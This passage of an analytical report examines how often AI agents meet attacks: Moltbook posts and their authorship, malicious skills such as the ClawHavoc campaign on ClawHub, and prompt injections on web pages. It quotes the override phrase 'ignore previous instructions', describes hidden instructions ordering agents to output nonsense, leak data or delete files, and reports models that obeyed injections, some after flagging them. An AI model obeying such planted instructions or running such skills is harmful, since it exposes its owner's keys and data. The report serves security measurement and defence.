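Since then, a few accounts have come to dominate the forum as a whole. During the viral phase, the ten most active accounts wrote 6% of posts. In Exame's sample from June to September, the top ten wrote 52%. Three of the accounts Exame examined posted about every three minutes, although the forum's published limit is one post every half hour. The share of posts about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%, and the share about how to build and run agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

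The harm counts above all end by March, so none covers this version of Moltbook. Jiang and colleagues' dataset, which has the best documented labels, holds about 1% of the more than 4 million posts that Garcia and colleagues analysed in their October revision. A new count would depend heavily on those ten accounts, and because agents now discuss security more, it would include more innocent posts that a classifier could mislabel as attacks.

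### Who writes the posts

Moltbook appealed to people because AI agents were supposedly writing everything, but researchers soon doubted this. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was no clear distinction between AI and humans on such sites. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, an "agent" there could be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a person, or a person. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how its writer posed as an agent and found mostly spam and scams.

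The Network Contagion Research Institute analysed about 47,000 early posts and called the question of whether humans or AIs wrote them "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of posts could settle at least some cases. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent that nobody prompts should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it will disturb the pattern.

Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same average but a value of about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Among the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% looked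 autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and 36.7% fell in between.

Li also traced six of the forum's viral stories, such as its lobster religion and its declarations of hostility to humans, to the accounts that started them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three posted at irregular intervals, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify. Four accounts, posting about 12 seconds apart, mass-produced 32% of the comments in Li's data.

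The method got an unplanned test when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand before the agents could post again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li sees this as confirmation that people were closely involved with the irregular accounts.

The timing evidence is weaker than it first appears. A scheduled agent can choose to post on one visit and stay silent on the next three, which produces uneven gaps with no human involved. The shutdown can also make a regular agent look human-prompted. If an agent's five gaps between posts were all four hours except for a 44-hour gap caused by the shutdown, it would score about 1.3 and look human-prompted unless the calculation excluded that gap. Such accounts would be especially common among those that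 came back quickly. For many accounts, the score is also calculated from just two or three gaps.

Errors in the opposite direction are also possible. As Exame notes of its own sample, regular timing is evidence of automation, not autonomy, because a person can write every word in advance and have a script publish it. Zhang and colleagues inferred that people run most agents interactively because activity peaked during North American and European business hours. That peak could also arise because many owners run OpenClaw on their own computers, and an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid. Li makes a good case that people started many of the most famous posts. The split of 26.5% to 36.8% is much less certain, and it describes accounts, so it doesn't give the share of harmful posts that humans wrote.

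Whether a person or a model wrote a post matters a great deal to anyone using the harmful share as evidence about how AI agents behave when left alone, but much less to someone whose agent reads the forum. A request to paste an API key into a reply is equally dangerous from either. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes an experiment in which human researchers planted posts containing a link, and agents at more than 1,000 different addresses followed it within a week.

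How far an agent should trust agreement among accounts depends partly on whether different people run them. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 3,734 accounts, nearly one in seven. The largest operation posted the same command for creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times under 136 names. An agent that looks for a second opinion before running that command could mistake one person's posts for independent support.

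## Malicious skills in public registries: estimates from 0.3% to 47%

A few prolific accounts distort the counts of malicious skills even more than they distort the counts of Moltbook posts. According to *ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese antivirus company Antiy (Antiy CERT), seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills to ClawHub on 31 January 2026. One of those accounts, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 of them.

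Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the audit that exposed the campaign, appeared the next day. Researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, checked each finding and traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills to what seemed to be one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Its skills had nearly identical instructions but different disguises, with 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, and 29 using names similar to ClawHub's. On Macs they installed Atomic Stealer, a password stealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

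Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, a share of 0.24% instead of 11.9%.

The lowest and highest estimates published since then both describe ClawHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry's own scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills by March. It gives 23% for Skills.sh and 6% for SkillsDirectory, two registries that mostly list skills stored on GitHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published ClawHub's verdicts as of 31 May, when only 0.3% of skills had the label "malicious".

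Most other estimates fall in between. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early February for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). *ClawdPwned*, an audit for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covered 2,556 skills. The antivirus company ESET scanned almost 900,000 skills from several registries for its *Threat Report H1 2026*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, also cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender.

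| Source | When (2026) | What it counted | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious, checked by a researcher | 11.9% |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | 824 found in total; over 10,700 listed | Malicious | About 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, via Unit 42 | Early February | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Malicious payload | About 17% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 534 of 3,984 skills | At least one critical issue, found by software | 13.4% |
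| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 76 of 3,984 skills | Malicious, confirmed by hand | At least 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 49 of 2,556 skills | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | Skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | Flagged by the registry's scanners | 46.8%, 23% and 6% |
| ESET | March to May | Over 25,000 of almost 900,000 skills | Suspicious | About 2.8% |
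| ESET | March to May | Over 3,000 of almost 900,000 skills | Malicious | About 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 25,504 of 67,453 ClawHub skills | Suspicious, by automated verdict | 37.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 of 67,453 ClawHub skills | Malicious, by automated verdict | 0.3% |

### Vulnerable, suspicious or malicious

Headlines tend to lump together vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills. A vulnerable skill has a legitimate purpose but contains a weakness that an attacker could use, such as an instruction that makes the agent print a password in plain text. A suspicious skill has features that call for a closer look, often because it takes more access than its description indicates. A malicious skill is designed to steal, do damage or take control.

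Many skills are vulnerable without being malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch text from web pages, forums or other outside sources, where an attacker could plant a prompt injection. These skills make their users easier to attack, but their authors have done nothing wrong. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads.

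In its own publicity, Snyk conflated skills that had any issue with skills that were malicious or contained prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 1,467 skills, or 36.8%, had at least one issue of any severity. Their reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious. But in the title of its blog post about the work, cited by Holzbauer and colleagues, Snyk reported "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The prompt injection detector had flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

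It is harder to tell how many of the skills in Snyk's 13.4% were malicious. The three detectors for "critical issues" look for hidden instructions, malicious code and downloads from dubious places, which are signs of attack rather than ordinary bugs. The download detector alone flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, about 430, and the ClawHavoc skills contained instructions for this kind of download. More than half of the 534 skills with critical issues may therefore have been malicious. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, because Snyk's reviewers did not have time to read everything the detectors flagged.

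ClawHub's "suspicious" label means that somebody should review a skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. Koc and colleagues consider it genuine, but it can also receive commands through a Telegram channel that its description doesn't properly disclose. It would be wrong to count such a skill as malware, though an owner would want to know about the channel.

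"Malicious" also has no fixed meaning. ESET blocked a skill that reads the user's API key from a settings file in order to evaluate videos with Google's Gemini model. ESET objected that the skill's author could later change the instructions and collect the key. ClawHub gave a clean verdict to a skill that handles health data and login tokens for the fitness service Whoop. Koc and colleagues defend this verdict, arguing that the skill is coherent and does what it claims. Because ESET considered what a skill's author could do later, it can class as malicious some skills that ClawHub would call clean.

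Some skills classified as malicious are attack tools that pose little danger to the person who installs them. ESET's malicious class includes skills for breaking into company networks and stealing credentials from them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that criminals leave some malicious skills for unwitting users to install and offer others to fellow attackers. ClawHub also labeled as malicious a browser tool that is openly promoted for bypassing websites' bot checks. Deployers most need to know how many of these skills would harm the installer, but neither ESET nor Koc and colleagues report that number for the skills they classify as malicious.

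### Why the scanners disagree

ClawHub had almost no screening when the ClawHavoc skills appeared. It soon let users report skills and automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported, according to The Hacker News. In February, VirusTotal began scanning every new upload and rescanning all active skills daily, The Decoder reported.

By the end of May, three scanners examined almost every skill on ClawHub. Each inspects a different layer:

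- VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services over the skill's files, mainly to find known malware.
- A static analyser searches the code and text for risky patterns, such as commands that run other programs or passwords left in the open.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess the instructions and the powers that a skill asks for.

A language model then takes the three results, along with details such as the skill's source, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the dataset, so the 206 malicious labels are a model's classifications. Koc and colleagues warn against treating these verdicts as the truth and decline to use them to estimate how common malicious skills are. Instead, they compare the scanners with each other, which doesn't require knowing which scanner is right.

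The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the registry, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

These figures partly reflect how often each scanner raises a flag. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%, so all three could not have flagged more than 6.6% of skills. If they had flagged skills independently, about 167 would have had three flags by chance. The actual number is nearly three times that, which is some agreement but not much. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. But even VirusTotal and the static analyser, which flagged similar numbers of skills, agreed on only 6.5% of the skills that either flagged.

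Much of this is because the scanners are designed to detect different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills judged suspicious but only 14 of the 206 judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. A skill that installs a known password stealer may request few permissions, while a legitimate tool for managing email has to request many. Another 50 of the malicious skills had no flag from any scanner, and the language model based its verdicts on their origin and other background details.

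The malicious share also depends on how the model classifies flagged skills. Of the 5,225 skills VirusTotal flagged, the model labelled 150 malicious, 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. If ClawHub had counted every flagged skill as malicious, its malicious share would have been at least 7.7%, about 25 times as high.

Holzbauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Skills.sh, where they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

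The share of skills a scanner flags can also change considerably over time. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data from about March, VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which it had a result. In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, it had flagged 8.0% of 65,640. A smaller share of the new skills may have been malicious, ClawHub may have removed some of those flagged earlier, or VirusTotal may have changed what it flags. The two datasets aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so a falling share of flagged skills is weak evidence that attackers have lost interest.

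### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Scanners usually examine a skill without the software project around it, so a script that reads passwords can look alarming even if it belongs to a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this missing context matters. They collected 238,180 different skills from the three registries and from GitHub. A skill counted as flagged only if Cisco's skill scanner rated it a high or critical risk and an analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored it above a set threshold. Because the same skill can appear in several projects, they counted each pairing of a skill and a repository separately, and found 8,153 flagged pairs.

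The researchers then left out every ClawHub skill, because ClawHub stores skills itself and there is no GitHub project to compare them with. They also left out skills at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 pairs at random from the rest and could download the repositories for 2,887.

A language model read extracts from each project's description and code, then judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately. Only 15 skill-project pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious at the end.

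The 0.52% is a share of the flagged pairs that had an available repository, not of all 238,180 skills. This is easy to misread, partly because the abstract reports that "only 0.52% remain suspicious" without repeating the denominator. Applying the same rate to all 8,153 flagged pairs would leave about 42, but that would be a guess because the excluded pairs include ClawHub's. Koi found ClawHavoc on ClawHub, so the study provides little evidence about the registry with the best documented malware problem.

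The test for what remained suspicious was also narrow. The 15 cases are those in which the skill fitted its project, the project looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool, so a malicious skill in an otherwise innocent project would not qualify. About another 4% of the pairs had a low overall context score, meaning that the skill had little connection to its project or the project was new and little used. Some of those could be malicious.

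To validate the result, two researchers independently inspected 20 of the flagged repositories. Two had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This suggests that most flags were false positives, but the sample is small. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would include no malicious ones about one time in twenty. The study is good evidence that scanners flag far too many skills outside ClawHub, but it doesn't show that only one flagged skill in 200 is dangerous.

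Counting by repository instead of by skill raises the share. On Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, the share was 61.4%. A project with 20 skills has 20 chances to trigger a scanner, so a large project is likely to look bad by this measure even if it is reputable.

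### Correcting a share for scanner errors

The formula for correcting a classifier's share also works for skill scanners. Medical statisticians usually write it with sensitivity, or recall, for the catch rate *s*, and with specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate *f*:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scanner flags malicious skills only slightly more often than benign ones, a small change in the share of skills it flags produces a large change in the estimated share that is malicious.

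A scanner's error rates should be measured on skills that the scanner did not help select. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but their reviewers had picked those skills from the ones the scan had flagged, so any malicious skills the scan missed could not lower that rate.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) independently tested nine skill scanners, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks. A language model wrote another 3,214, each of which the researchers kept only after running it in an isolated environment and confirming that it behaved maliciously. The other 27 came from the test files of existing scanners.

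Snyk's scanner makes a useful example, because Skills.sh uses Snyk too. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, it had flagged 3,571 of 46,414 skills there, or 7.7%. In MalSkillBench it caught 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 of the 4,000 benign ones, a specificity of 97.95%. Assuming that the scanner performs the same way on Skills.sh, the corrected share is

(0.0769 + 0.9795 − 1) / (0.287 + 0.9795 − 1) = 0.0564 / 0.2665 ≈ 21%

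On the 703 skills from real attacks, the same scanner caught 77.2%. Using that figure for sensitivity gives

(0.0769 + 0.9795 − 1) / (0.772 + 0.9795 − 1) = 0.0564 / 0.7515 ≈ 7.5%

The estimate falls by almost two-thirds even though the number of flagged skills is the same. The estimate based on VirusTotal's results on ClawHub changes even more. VirusTotal flagged 8.0% of skills in May, and its recall in MalSkillBench was 21.6% overall and 87.9% on real attacks. Dividing the flagged share by recall gives a corrected share of 37% using the overall figure, or 9% using the figure for real attacks.

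Recall on real attacks is the better choice if the malicious skills now in a registry resemble those from early 2026. The invented skills cover 108 combinations of method and purpose about equally, and attackers have rarely used most of those combinations. But the real sample is also biased, because two accounts uploaded 81% of it and 87% of its skills were there to deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly, so its recall would fall sharply if attackers shifted to the second kind.

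Specificity matters even more when malicious skills are rare, and MalSkillBench probably overstates it. Its 4,000 benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues regard them as a demanding test because attackers often imitate popular skills. But these skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it is not surprising that VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four of them. Less popular, unscreened skills may well be wrongly flagged more often.

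A small drop in specificity is enough to remove most of the corrected share in the Snyk example:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7% | 97.95% | 21.2% |
| 77.2% | 97.95% | 7.5% |
| 77.2% | 95% | 3.7% |
| 77.2% | 93% | 1.0% |

At a specificity of about 92.3%, false positives alone would account for every flag, so the corrected share would be zero. At lower specificities, the formula gives a negative share, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the registry. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that a flagged share alone is weak evidence of how many skills are malicious.

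### Removals, growth and downloads

The date of a count can matter as much as the definition. Antiy CERT's timeline lists only four malicious skills on ClawHub before 31 January. A day after the mass upload, Koi found 341. ClawHub then removed most of them, and when Antiy CERT published its report on 5 February, at least 60 of the 3,498 remaining skills (1.7%) were malicious.

Antiy CERT also searched the registry's history and found 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of them. If each package was a separate skill and ClawHub had removed no benign ones, attackers had uploaded 1,184 of 4,622 skills, or about 26%. The true share may be lower, because Antiy CERT may have counted some skills more than once. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill once, however many versions it had, and found that ClawHub had hosted 3,984 skills in total by 3 February.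 Even half of 26% would be several times the 1.7% visible after the removals.

Koi's later figure has a related problem. The 824 malicious skills are all those Koi had found by 16 February, including some that ClawHub had already removed, while the 10,700 are only those listed at the time, so dividing one by the other overstates the malicious share that day. Timing might also explain why *ClawdPwned* found only 49 likely malicious skills in a registry nearly the same size as the one Koi audited. None of the five examples in the paper's abstract comes from hightower6eu, which is consistent with the researchers having collected the skills before the mass upload or after the removals.

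The 206 malicious skills were still listed on 31 May, after the registry had been blocking and removing such skills for almost four months. A registry that catches most malicious uploads will have a low malicious share even while it is under heavy attack.

Growth in the number of skills also lowers the malicious share. Between March and May, the number of skills ESET had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, so the malicious share fell from 1% to about 0.3%. The share it rated suspicious fell even faster, from about 17% to 2.8%. A skill chosen at random was less likely to be malicious in May than in March, but people and agents search for something specific, and attackers name their skills to match those searches.

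Downloads are therefore a better guide to exposure than listings, though they can mislead. The 60 malicious skills that Antiy CERT found still available had 14,285 downloads in total, about 238 each. Snyk reports that a single malicious skill called "clawhub" had 7,743 downloads by the time ClawHub removed it on 3 February. A count of listings would give the 60 skills sixty times the weight of that one, even though they had less than twice as many downloads.

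Installs are also very unevenly spread. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, only 755 of the 62,219 skills on Skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs. A malicious skill in this group reaches far more agents than hundreds of copies that nobody finds.

The security company Zenity Labs found the malicious family with 1.7 million installs on Skills.sh. According to TechRadar, the attackers had copied existing skills under similar names and added instructions for stealing credentials only later. An early count would therefore have classed the copies as benign. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the total, which covers every install of every skill in the family, does not represent separate victims. Some installs probably took place before the skills turned harmful. Despite the high install total, a family of 80 such skills would have made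 up less than 0.1% of the 86,800 that Skills.sh listed in March. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it by hand.

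## The open web: hostile pages, and hostile visitors using agents' names

An agent that never visits Moltbook or installs a skill still reads web pages when its owner asks it to compare hotels or look up a supplier. Anyone who runs a website, or posts a comment or an advert on one, can put instructions for agents into its pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for such instructions in 1.2 billion pages. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and belonged to 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a single server name, which usually corresponds to one website.) A program searched every page for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variants with other verbs or nouns. It found 27,860 matches. After checking them, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 prompt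 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rate is

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8.1 pages per million

or about one page in 124,000, far below the one post in 68 that 10a Labs labelled malicious on Moltbook. By host, it is 11.5 per million.

The paper's abstract gives a larger total, about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. The researchers found the extra 3,312 injections by searching directly for the phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. Those searches returned only matches, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by Common Crawl's 24.8 million would give 82 per million, seven times the actual rate in Common Crawl.

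### Why most of the matches were false

Of the 27,860 matches, 57% were not injections. Tutorials, news articles and program code contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", usually because they explain the attack. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected examples in a browser, and reviewed the remaining cases one by one to determine whether the text worked as an instruction to an AI system or quoted one.

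They made an exception for HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display, and accepted every match there as genuine. This is reasonable because people don't publish tutorials in headers. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed injections were in headers. Outside the headers, only about 30% of matches were real.

A classifier that wrongly flagged only one in every 10,000 clean pages would produce about 120,000 false positives in this archive. Because real injections are so rare, that would be twelve false positives for every page that contains one.

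### Pages, hosts and motives

The people who wrote the injections fall into three groups, and each looks large or small depending on the unit:

| Who wrote it | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as employers posting job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Users' comments account for 1.3% of the affected pages but 28% of the affected hosts. One line in a server's settings can go out with thousands of pages, so Khodayari and colleagues prefer to count operators' injections by host. For job boards and marketplaces they also look at pages, because many people may have written the adverts on one host. In their combined data, one host had 540 pages telling AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject. Counting by page would give 540 attempts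 at manipulation, though one person probably made the decision.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Many of them were trying to keep AI systems away from their work or to find out which visitors were machines. Some employers use job adverts to instruct AI assistants to start the application with a set phrase, so they can spot applicants who let a program write for them. Other pages carry notices forbidding companies to train models on their contents. The most common template, on 373 hosts, is a command for the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

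The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections, including those from Censys and Shodan, by purpose. One injection could have several:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
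| Manipulating reputation, such as demanding a good review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the categories overlap heavily. The counts in the table add up to 20,249, nearly 5,000 more than the number of injections. On one page, someone who seems to be an angry publisher rather than a thief demands random numbers and then warns that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

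Attempts to do serious damage were rare. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, 157 of the disruptive injections contained commands such as one to delete a database. These two kinds appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be 0.13 per million, or about one page in eight million. Some of the pages' authors were surely joking. Milder injections can still harm an agent's owner, for instance if an agent comparing suppliers recommends one because of an instruction on that supplier's page.

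Many of the injections were also old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. About two-thirds of the copies from a year before already had an injection, as did 93% of the copies from three months before. The sample included only pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it left out pages whose owners had removed one earlier in the year. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that injections became more common.

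### What models did with the pages

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random, each with a page it appeared on. They had 13 language models summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read every answer. They counted a model as complying if it followed the injected instruction instead of the request for a summary.

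| What the model received | Complied | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 8%" is for the three smallest models, which complied in 24 of 300 trials on plain text. The other ten models complied in 31 of 4,000 trials across all formats. These ten included two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, which together complied in 5 of 800 trials.

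The researchers attribute the difference between formats to page code, which reveals the text an author has hidden. An instruction in white letters on a white background looks suspicious in HTML, where the model can see the colour settings, but looks like any other sentence in plain text. About 87% of the injections in the combined data were invisible to a human visitor, so this clue is often available.

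Part of the difference could also be because HTML pages and full responses were too long for some models to process, since a model that fails before answering can't comply. Leaving out the failed trials raises compliance only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text. Removing the page code also removes the headers, so any sampled injection that was only in a header could not have worked on plain text. The 3.9% may therefore understate the risk from instructions that remain in the text.

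The commercial models pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six of the 5,200 trials, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These compliance rates are hard to apply to deployed agents. Each of the 100 injections counted once, whether it appeared on one page or thousands, so the rates don't show how likely a typical injected page is to succeed. The models also had no tools or accounts, so complying meant writing the wrong thing in a summary. An agent might behave better or worse when following the instruction requires a tool call.

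### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's security researchers describe a scan of several editions of Common Crawl. A program found pages with known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each phrase seemed out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. As in the other scan, most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection.

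Google found many pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the tone of an answer. Some website authors asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others asked them to promote the author's business over its rivals. One page was designed to trap unwanted agents by sending them to a second page that never finished loading. Google divided the malicious instructions into data theft and destruction. Its example of theft was a website author's experiment, and its example of destruction was a command to delete every file on the user's machine, which it thought unlikely to succeed. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

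Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Reuse is common, with 54 templates covering 95% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data. But shared wording is weak evidence of a campaign, because a well-known joke or a snippet recommended on a blog would also spread to hundreds of sites without anyone organising it.

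The most quoted result from Google's scan is that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of malicious pages in either month, so the increase could have been, for example, from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. In an archive of 2.5 billion pages, those starting counts would be one page in 100 million and one in 100,000. Chance alone could easily explain the smaller increase but not the larger one.

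The number of malicious pages found also depends on the size of the archive. Google puts each monthly edition at two to three billion pages. If the same share of pages were malicious, an edition of three billion would contain 50% more malicious pages than one of two billion. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted the 32% for this. A single operator could also produce much of the rise by adding a malicious line to every page of a large site.

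Khodayari and colleagues, citing Google, suggest that injections may have become more common since October 2025. That is plausible, but the increase would be small in absolute terms. If Google's malicious category was about as rare as data theft and destructive commands were in Khodayari and colleagues' study, a 32% increase would take it from 0.13 to 0.17 pages per million.

### What the scans miss

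Both scans began by searching for a list of known phrases, so they could find only injections that contained one of them. For example, a hotel's page might state that travel assistants must confirm a booking by sending the guest's passport number to a certain address. A phrase search would miss this because it doesn't tell the agent to ignore anything. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task directly, but this partly reflects their search list, much of which consisted of phrases for doing that. They describe their count as a lower bound and add that it may miss injections in other languages or in images.

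Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, so it leaves out most social media, which Google reserved for a separate study, and private material such as email, where an attacker can choose the victim. A site can send harmless pages to a crawler and hostile ones to an agent it recognises, and neither scan would detect this.

Injection rates measured on Common Crawl give a forgotten blog the same weight as a newspaper's front page, so they may differ from the rates agents encounter. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher ones among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. An agent that sticks to well-known sites therefore probably meets fewer injections than the average suggests. But rates were elevated even among some popular sites for job listings, shopping and web hosting, and an agent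 looking for work or bargains will spend its time on job and shopping sites.

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one of the confirmed injections about every four months, and an injection that tried to steal data or run a destructive command less than once every 20 years. A million such agents would together encounter more than 100 of these dangerous injections every day. Attackers who know what agents search for can make such encounters considerably more likely.

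### Visitors under borrowed names

Website owners, in turn, need to know which of their visitors are agents and which of those agents are hostile. When a program requests a page, it identifies itself with a short line of text called a user-agent string. The program's author can write anything there. Many sites admit well-known crawlers based on this line alone, as IT Brief New Zealand notes, so an attacker has good reason to use a trusted name.

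Between 16 May and 15 November 2026, the security company Cequence collected data from the businesses it protects. Of the visits that claimed to come from agents of Perplexity, an AI search company, 63% were probing for secrets such as configuration files and keys, or for administrators' control panels, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Cequence warned that any bot can use Perplexity's name and that the figure did not show that Perplexity was behind the probing.

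Attackers' scripts pose as Perplexity's agents, so the 63% doesn't measure what those agents did, even if every visit in the count was hostile. On Moltbook, people posed as agents to post, whereas these scripts pose as a particular company's agents. A site that blocks the company's agent name turns away the real agents, while the attackers pick another name.

The percentage is based on a small number of visits. Cequence blocked 37,917 probing visits under all agents' names in six months. The daily count rose from fewer than 30 in May to a peak of around 1,450 in mid-October. If Cequence blocked nearly all the probing it saw, no more than about 60,000 visits can have been made under Perplexity's name, or some 330 a day. One persistent attacker could have made most of those visits. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who posed as 32 AI bots to hunt for credentials.

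Other estimates of how often visitors use false names vary widely. DataDome's *ai traffic report* found that nearly 2.4% of requests claiming to be PerplexityBot, Perplexity's crawler, were fraudulent in early 2026, the highest rate for any agent it tracked. Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, checked the logs of one brand-new website. A new site has few genuine visitors, so a handful of busy impostors can make up most of its traffic. DataDome and Cequence differ in the sites they watch, the months they cover and the Perplexity programs they count. They also measured different things, since a fake crawler may copy articles without looking for a password. The gap between 2.4% and 63% therefore doesn't show whether impersonation increased during the year.

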